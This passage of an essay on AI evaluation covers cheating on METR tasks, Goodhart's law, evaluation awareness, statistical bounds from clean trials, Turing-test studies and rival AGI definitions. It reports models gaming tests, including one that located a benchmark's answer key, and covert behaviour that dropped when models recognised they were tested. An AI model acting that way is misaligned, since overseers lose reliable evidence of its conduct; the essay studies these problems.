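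| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measure of what Sol can do. A smaller example shows why they differ so much. Suppose a student is given ten problems, solves three honestly, fails three and copies the answers to four. She gets 30% if the examiner fails the copied answers, 50% if he ignores them and 70% if he accepts them. Without copying, she might have got anything from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the four she could have solved. Ignoring the copied answers gives a fair estimate only if she is as likely to copy on easy problems as on hard ones. When METR left out the attempts in which Sol cheated,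 it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

The standard method also fails to separate ability from obedience. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might change a model's time horizon without changing its ability. METR had to use other evidence, including scores that OpenAI shared and the general trend in AI, to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

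### Goodhart's law

The more depends on a test score, the more people tend to game the test. This is *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

Suppose a pupil has ten hours to prepare for a statistics exam. Each hour of study raises both her understanding and her mark by one point, while each hour spent memorising model answers raises her mark by three points without improving her understanding. If the mark doesn't matter, she may as well study, and both go up by ten points. If a scholarship depends on it, she has a reason to memorise instead, which raises her mark by thirty points but leaves her understanding unchanged. She may then finish ahead of someone who knows more statistics, even though the marks ranked the pupils roughly correctly when nobody had a reason to game the exam.

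In the opinion essay *Evaluating Intelligence*, Pesce (2026) argues that the SAT, the American college admissions test, came to measure preparation for the SAT. He thinks AI companies also prepare for benchmarks, because the scores influence customers, investors and regulators. The essay provides no data to separate gaming from real improvement, but the incentives it describes are clear enough.

Goodhart's law has exceptions. A learner who practises parking only to pass her driving test still learns to park. A target does little harm when the easiest way to raise the score is to acquire the ability, as in Levesque's example of adding twenty long numbers, where any table of answers would be impossibly large. A test designer can therefore try to make gaming the test harder than learning the ability. Millière draws a different lesson from the law in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*,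 arguing that researchers should stop chasing high scores and study the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

### Recognising a test

A test-taker that knows it is being tested can hide an ability or behave better than usual, but this knowledge alone can't give it an ability it lacks. A conscript might fail a hearing test on purpose to avoid the army. A job applicant can falsely claim that he never loses his temper, but claiming to play the piano well won't get him through an audition.

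A system can also game a test by recognising it and looking up the answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it inferred from the form of the questions that they belonged to a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. This took considerable skill at web research, but the resulting answers were no longer evidence that the model could research the questions themselves.

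Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. The phrase needn't imply that the model is conscious. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested this ability by asking twelve models to classify 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model did best within each of the three companies' model families tested.

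The judges may have been reacting partly to style. Every judge, including those from other companies, found records generated by Anthropic's Claude models more like real use. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

Other evidence suggests that models sometimes notice they are being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it, because written reasoning can be incomplete. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to the research. *Evaluation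 Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity also distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUC above 0.7.

Recognising a test affects a model's score only if it changes what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detecting a test and behaving differently in it do not always occur together. The clearest evidence of an effect comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, they trained models not to act covertly against their instructions, which made covert behaviour rarer but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the improvement therefore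 seems to have depended on recognising the test.

### What 300 clean trials can show

If a system does nothing wrong in a large number of trials, a tester may want to conclude that it will rarely do so in use. Statistics allows this under certain conditions. Let p be the chance of a failure on any one trial. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

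(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A 1% bound is not very reassuring for a system that people use 100,000 times a day, since it allows up to 1,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

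The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample from the conditions of use. We learn little about how someone copes with a motorway in the rain from watching them drive round an empty car park three hundred times. The calculation also assumes that the test-taker can't tell the trials from real use, or at least behaves the same way in both. A driver who slows down for speed cameras will have a perfect record on camera however fast he drives elsewhere.

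Suppose a model recognises 90% of the 300 trials as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other thirty trials are evidence of how it behaves in use. If those thirty are otherwise typical of real use, the bound is 3/30, or 10%, rather than 1%. If the model recognises every trial, there is no bound. The tester usually doesn't know which case applies.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as the difference between a model's behaviour in the two settings:

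ED = P_T − P_D

- P_T is how often the model behaves in a certain way under test-like conditions.
- P_D is how often it does so in conditions like those of real use.

In one of their examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer accepts anything up to 10%. If scheming is 20 percentage points rarer in tests than in use, ED is −0.20 and the real rate is 25%, which is well over the limit even though the test result looks safe.

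They also prove that no average score can reveal this difference. Suppose model A behaves well in every test-like situation and badly in every real one, while model B behaves well half the time in both. Averaged over an equal mixture of the two settings, each scores 50%, but ED is 1 for A and 0 for B. More trials would only make the 50% estimate more precise. To tell the models apart, the tester has to score each setting separately and compare the results. An ordinary test is even less useful, because it contains only test-like situations, so A would get full marks.

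Vishwarupe and colleagues don't conclude that such tests are worthless. If a model does something in a test, it can do it under those conditions, but the result is much weaker evidence of how often it will do it elsewhere. Since intelligence is mostly a matter of what a system can do, recognition of the test is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of intelligence.

### Remedies and what they leave open

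Fresh questions prevent exposure to the exact items, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar ones. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the test is meant to measure. Practice does increase skill at one kind of puzzle, but it defeats the purpose of a test of how someone copes with something new. Fresh questions also have to be as hard as the old ones, or the scores can't be compared. OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers mark, though it admits that these take a lot of resources.

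Keeping the questions private keeps them useful for longer, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. This drawback is serious because three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release and still missed dozens of faults. Secrecy also doesn't help if the marking is lenient or the test is easy to recognise.

An examiner can ask follow-up questions, as in Turing's viva. A student who had copied the convoluted proof would probably struggle to explain why it needed a certain step, or to adapt it if the examiner changed an assumption. If no helper is in the room, follow-up questions work well against both leaked answers and outside help. But they depend on the examiner's skill, as the success of Eugene Goostman shows, and candidates who get different questions are harder to compare.

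In *adversarial testing*, the tester looks for the situations in which a system is most likely to fail. The mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence added were a simple example. A single failure proves that the system can fail, which random trials might take years to discover. But if the tester finds no failures, she can't use 3/n, because she did not choose her trials at random and may have searched badly. In *Intelligence Testing*, an older interview, Bowman and Schiefer, then both researchers at Anthropic, discussed what happens when a model can guess that someone is testing it. Bowman thought that to be confident, testers would have to try the model in an effectively unlimited number of situations. Schiefer hoped to measure a model in many ways and to watch earlier versions for the skills that deception requires.

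Testers can also make the test harder to distinguish from real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest repeating a task in a realistic setting, comparing the results, and removing possible clues that it is a test one at a time to see which matter. They would treat the claim about real use as unsettled if nobody can construct a convincing version of it. The comparison may still mislead if the model notices clues in the realistic setting that people miss.

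Inspecting a model's internals may reveal that it has recognised a test even when its answers don't. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that this shows only that the model represents its situation in some way, and the tester still has to find out whether its behaviour changes. Outside testers often lack the access to inspect a model like this. An employer can't check an applicant's sincerity in a comparable way, and has to rely on references and a trial period.

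### Whether gaming counts against a common interface

Gaming would refute the common-interface claim only if it made behaviour useless as evidence about machines but not about people. After the Brown results, Serrano abandoned take-home exams and stopped counting homework towards the final grade, but he continued to examine his students by their answers. One kind of test had failed under one set of conditions, and exams have invigilators partly because people cheat.

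Pesce instead argues that tests of people and machines fail for the same reasons because both test general intelligence. But Goodhart's law applies to any score that someone has a reason to raise, including scores that have nothing to do with intelligence. A hospital, for example, can game a waiting-time target by sending patients home early. The fact that tests of people and machines can both be gamed is therefore no evidence for or against a shared ability.

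Gaming can still affect pupils and models unequally. A pupil may have seen a few past papers, while a model may have read most of those ever published, so the same public exam might be a reasonably secure test of the pupil but a nearly worthless test of the model. Giving both new questions would remove much of this difference. The tester can also enforce the same rule against outside help by watching the pupil and cutting off the model's internet access.

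A system that recognised every test and changed its behaviour each time would be a harder case, because no test could expose it, though its behaviour in ordinary use could. Employers put new staff on probation for much the same reason. A defender of the common-interface claim can therefore still judge systems by their behaviour, but has to accept that a test session will not always be enough. Waiting to see how a system behaves in use may be acceptable if the worry is that it is hiding some of its intelligence. The case for also examining its internal workings is much stronger if the worry is serious harm, because the evidence from use may come too late.

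## What should count as success

A tester who has ruled out gaming still has to decide which scores are good enough, because the interface doesn't determine the pass mark. Two driving examiners could watch the same drive and note the same six small errors, but disagree about whether the driver passed because one allows up to five errors and the other up to ten.

### The average or the weakest ability

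Suppose a tester gives a person and a model marks out of 100 for three abilities:

| | Mathematics | Writing | Remembering new facts | Average | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model | 100 | 95 | 10 | 68.3 | 10 |

The model has a higher average score than the person, 68.3 to 60, but its lowest score on any ability is 10, while the person's is 60. Both calculations are correct, and the tests themselves give no reason to prefer either.

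An average lets a strength make up for a weakness. That suits a quiz team member, who can leave the sport questions to a teammate. The weakest score matters more when one failure ruins everything. For example, a pilot who scores 100 for take-off, 95 for navigation and 10 for landing is unsafe.

The average also depends on how the abilities are weighted. The table weights mathematics, writing and memory equally. If memory counts for more and the other two share the rest equally, the person's average passes the model's once memory has about 43% of the weight.

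People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so ranking them by average score or by weakest score often gives a similar order. A model can be excellent at one task and very poor at another that people find easy, so the choice between average and weakest score matters more when testing models.

### Passing for a person

A well-known criterion for success is that judges can't tell a machine from a person. If we treat Turing's forecast as a pass mark, a machine passes when average interrogators identify it correctly at most 70% of the time after five minutes. Any such mark requires choosing who judges, how long they have and how often they may be right. *Types and Degrees of Turing Indistinguishability; Thinking and Consciousness* (2025) varies all three. In its easy version, ordinary users chat for about five minutes, and the machine passes if 20% of them guess wrong. In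 its hard version, experts have an hour or more, and the machine fails if even 55% of them are right.

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen have run the most systematic series of such tests on language models. In their early experiments, each judge talked to a single partner and decided whether it was a person. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games when it had its best instructions. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they did so in 54% of five-minute conversations. Judges in the two studies recognised real people as people only 66% and 67% of the time, so a rule that required 70% would have failed the average human.

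Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, returned to Turing's arrangement, in which the judge has to choose between a person and a machine. The judges were students and paid online workers, and each game lasted up to five minutes. The researchers told some models only that they were in a Turing test and should try to convince the judge that they were human. They told others to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s.

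| Machine | How often judges chose it as the human | Meets Turing's figure (judges right at most 70% of the time) | Chosen at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Yes | No |
| ELIZA | 23% | No | No |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | No | No |

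The same games therefore give four passes or two, depending on the pass mark. Turing's figure also looks rather low in hindsight. Online workers identified ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as the machine only about 73% of the time, so it came within three points of passing with this group.

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is an odd kind of success, because a perfect imitation would leave judges guessing and win only half its games. If the judges had reversed all their verdicts, they would have been right 73% of the time. They evidently detected some difference between the model and the people but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

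Longer conversations didn't solve the problem. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations and the newer GPT-5. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges chose GPT-5 with a persona as the human 59% of the time and Llama with a persona 56%, but ELIZA only 17%.

### Human-like mistakes

The judges in the five-minute games mostly didn't test intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style. Some of the most accurate verdicts relied on a partner's ignorance, as when a judge chose as the human the partner who "didn't know something that any AI should know".

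A machine can therefore do better by appearing to know less. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones instructed one version of GPT-4o to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. People who read the transcripts took this version for human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the real people. When the instructions were only to seem human, the figure was 30%. The misspellings presumably did not make GPT-4o better at reasoning.

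Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that passing the test requires making mistakes, because it tests for average human intelligence and average people get things wrong. He thought models like ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, since developers want them to be correct, but accepted that someone could train a model to make normal human errors. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, written instructions were enough for a model to pass. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

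Whether a machine can pass as human is worth measuring if the worry is that machines will impersonate people online. But it is a poor criterion for intelligence, because a machine can fail by answering better than a person would. The results don't refute Dennett's defence of a much more searching test, since few of these judges questioned their partners in the way he had in mind.

### Reward and the choice of reference computer

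Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't reward human mistakes. But it gives simpler environments more weight, and an environment's complexity, K, depends on which computer the tester uses as a reference. A chess environment can be described in a few bits on a computer with a built-in command for chess, but a computer without one needs a long program that spells out the rules.

We can see the effect by returning to Agent A, which did better in the first environment of the earlier example, and Agent B, which did better in the second. On another reference computer, the second environment might have the shorter program:

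| Reference computer | K of first environment | K of second environment | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 0.2125 | 0.1875 |
| Alternative | 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.28125 |

Neither agent has changed, but B is now ahead.

Such differences can be large, even though changing the computer changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of ten bits changes the weight by a factor of 1,024.

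Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that changing the reference computer can move an agent from the highest possible score to near the bottom. The agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the top score on the reference computer it was designed for. They constructed an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and gives full reward for ever if it is any other action. They then chose a reference computer that gives this environment nearly all the weight. AIXI now scores close to 0, and every agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1, however badly it does in other environments.

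A tester can use a similar trick to bring any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, very close to the maximum score. The tester puts most of the weight on an environment that cuts off all reward as soon as an agent acts differently from the favoured agent. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

The proof relies on rigged reference computers, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural, so it doesn't show that ordinary choices would produce such absurd rankings. But nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a reference computer natural. Leike and Hutter describe a failed mathematical attempt to find one. Requiring a short translation to some standard computer doesn't solve this, because someone still has to choose the standard.

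Schools face a milder version of this problem. A head teacher could put almost any pupil at the top of the class by giving 99.9% of the marks to one well-chosen question, but everyone would see that he had rigged the exam. Sensible teachers can still disagree about how much algebra should count compared with geometry, and their choices may change which of two good pupils comes first.

### Efficiency in learning something new

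François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill on novel tasks (as summarised in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones, 2026). The ARC-AGI tests come from this idea. By this criterion, a chess program that plays brilliantly but can't learn draughts would get little credit for its skill at chess.

To compare efficiency, a tester has to decide how much learning each test-taker had already done. Suppose a person and a model both start a new game at 20% and reach 80%. The person needs 50 moves and the model needs 25, but they have different histories:

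| What counts as practice | Person | Model | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in the new game | 50 | 25 | Model, by a factor of 2 |
| Earlier hours on similar games | 500 | 50,000 | Person, by a factor of 100 |

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the new game, so it is closer to the first row. That choice is reasonable, but someone who thinks models need far too much training will prefer the second row.

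Even if we agreed to count everything that prepared a human or a model for a test, we would have no common unit for it. A baby inherits a brain shaped by evolution, and a model begins its training without anything comparable. We could treat the training like evolution and leave it out of the count, or treat it like childhood and include it. It probably resembles both, and there is no way to convert years of evolution into an equivalent amount of text.

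Test designers can reduce the problem by removing tasks that depend on specialised knowledge, as ARC-AGI-3 does by leaving out letters and numbers. But they can't remove the benefit of all prior knowledge, since someone who has played many puzzle games will know to try each button.

Prior knowledge matters a great deal if the purpose of a test is to compare the test-takers' talent, including when one of them is a machine, but it matters less if the purpose is to predict what a test-taker will do next. An employer who needs an Italian speaker by June can prefer the candidate who already knows Spanish without asking which candidate has more natural talent.

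### A profile of human abilities

Another approach is to list what people can do and check a machine against the list. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

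| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

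GPT-5 is a real case of the difference between an average and a weakest ability. It got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which involves things like recalling the plot of a film from last weekend. Its average across the ten abilities is 57%, and its lowest is 0%. (Newer models may have quite different profiles.)

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%. At that level the two rules give the same result, because a system can average 100% only with full marks for everything. Below 100%, their results can differ widely. A total of 90% might mean nine perfect abilities and one missing entirely, or a small gap in each of the ten. The profile is therefore more informative than the total, and helps show what a system would need to improve.

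Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on people because they regard them as the only existing example of general intelligence, and they limit it to human-level AI. A list of human abilities is the right basis for testing whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do. It is less obvious why a machine that lacks one of those abilities couldn't be generally intelligent in some other way.

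The same doubt arises with people. A deaf adult could lose most or all of the points for auditory processing, and someone with severe amnesia might get almost none for storing new memories. We wouldn't conclude that either lacked general intelligence, although the amnesia would be a serious problem in many jobs.

Caution is also needed because the groups in the list come from patterns in human scores, which machines may not follow. The memory retrieval group, for instance, includes both producing ideas quickly and not making things up. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each got 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. Two models aren't enough to overturn the grouping, but their scores suggest that a machine can do much better on one ability than another even when the two are correlated in people.

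### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think the search for one number is a mistake. They reject what they call the linear model, which places every intelligent being on a line from less to more intelligent. They propose instead that AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with surprising failures in others.

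They accept a definition of general intelligence close to Legg and Hutter's, but they don't think anyone can list and weight all the possible goals and environments without making arbitrary choices. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another about as plausible might give a very different result.

They also object to using human beings as the standard. Apes can't spell, but they presumably have general intelligence. People can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and would be helpless in the deep sea. Human tests tend to leave out such tasks because people design them around what people can do. The standard also changes. Mastery of chess seemed a high point of human intellect until computers achieved it.

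Testers therefore can't conclude from a few silly mistakes that a system lacks general intelligence, or from a high IQ score that it has broad abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that performance on IQ puzzles may correlate with wider abilities in people, but that gives us no reason to expect the same correlation in a machine.

Their argument works well against precise rankings of systems with different strengths, such as the person and the model in the first example, but it doesn't rule out all rankings. If a second model scored 70, 90 and 65, it would beat the person on every ability, and so on any average or minimum of the three scores. The ranking would still depend on which abilities the tester chose, but not on how the tester combined the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

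A *Science* article from August 2026, "The next Turing tests", goes further and questions human likeness as a goal. Its seven authors include José Hernández-Orallo, who helped to design the universal test. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, the Cambridge institute where one of the other authors works, describes three standpoints that the article proposes instead. *Diversity* concerns whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. *Partnership* concerns whether working with it makes people more capable or leaves them dependent and less skilled, and *systemicity* concerns whether its use benefits society as a whole.

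The secondary-school students who did worse in mathematics once they lost their AI tool show why partnership matters, since a test of the tool alone would have missed this effect. Their results help a school decide whether to use the tool in that way, but they don't measure the tool's intelligence. A hospital may likewise refuse to hire a brilliant surgeon because she bullies the nurses, without doubting her intelligence. Partnership and systemicity therefore can't replace a measure of ability, though they may matter more to someone deciding whether to use a system.

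### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones groups the rival definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, then applies each group to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. His evidence comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition measures | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
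| Replacement of human workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Position on a scale of AI capabilities | No |
| A profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Nothing, because the term is too unclear to use | Refuses to give a yes or no |

This helps to explain why Chen and colleagues say that language models are already generally intelligent, while Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a score of only 57%. They disagree partly about what should count, so another test result may not settle the matter. Aguilera Briones says that the leading definitions measure different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one.

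He also rates the definitions on five criteria for whether they are fit to guide public decisions, and asks who wrote each one, who benefits from it, who can certify a result and who can revise the threshold. A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help and effort the tester allows. The choice of humans matters a lot in ARC-AGI-3, where the baseline includes only people who finished.

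The definition of success matters in practice because a declaration that AGI has arrived might affect regulation, contracts or the value of a company. Outsiders have reason to check a definition proposed by a company that would profit from it, although the company's interest doesn't make the definition wrong.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, designed the criteria and did the scoring himself. He says others need to repeat the exercise before anyone can treat it as validated. The comparison is still useful for showing where the definitions disagree.

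### Measuring before there is a theory

A defender of intelligence testing can reply that scientists often measure something before they understand it. People used thermometers for well over a century before physicists had a satisfactory theory of temperature. Makers marked the level of the liquid in freezing water and in boiling water, then divided the distance between the marks. Mercury and alcohol thermometers made this way agree at the two marks but differ somewhat in between. Researchers could investigate these differences and build better instruments without first settling what temperature was.

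Intelligence tests can improve in a similar way. Testers can check that random behaviour scores near zero and that adults do better than six-year-olds, and they can investigate why two tests give conflicting results. The lack of an agreed definition is therefore no reason to stop testing.

But early thermometers at least all gave a higher reading for boiling water than for ice. Whether the person or the model comes first depends on whether we compare their average scores or their weakest ones, and measuring the three abilities better wouldn't change that. Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity, while intelligence may be more like physical fitness. A sprinter and a marathon runner are both fit, and a doctor can measure their speed, strength and endurance accurately without deciding which of them is fitter.

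### A pass mark for each purpose

One way to avoid the disagreement is to set a separate criterion for each purpose, as *Types and Degrees of Turing Indistinguishability; Thinking and Consciousness* does for the Turing test. A customer-service program might only need to seem human to ordinary people in short conversations on a few topics, while users of an artificial companion might expect hours of conversation but forgive an occasional lapse.

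Professional licensing works on the same principle. The body that licenses pilots doesn't need a general theory of ability. It asks what a pilot has to do and requires a minimum standard in each essential skill. We can do the same with the person and the model from the first example:

| Job | Minimum marks | Person (60, 60, 60) | Model (100, 95, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing mathematics textbooks | 90 in mathematics and writing | Fails | Passes |
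| Looking after patients overnight | 50 in all three abilities | Passes | Fails |

The two results are consistent, and neither job requires an overall winner. People still set the pass marks, but a hospital can defend them by pointing to what happens when a carer forgets which patient has already had a dose. A pass mark for general intelligence is much harder to defend in this way.

A licensing exam designed for people may need extra questions before it can be used on a machine, to test abilities that examiners take for granted in people. A nursing exam doesn't check whether candidates know that a patient who has left the room can't hear them, because nearly every adult does. If machine intelligence is as strange as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, a model could pass the written exam and still get something like this wrong. Human candidates could be given the extra questions too, and nearly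 all of them would pass.
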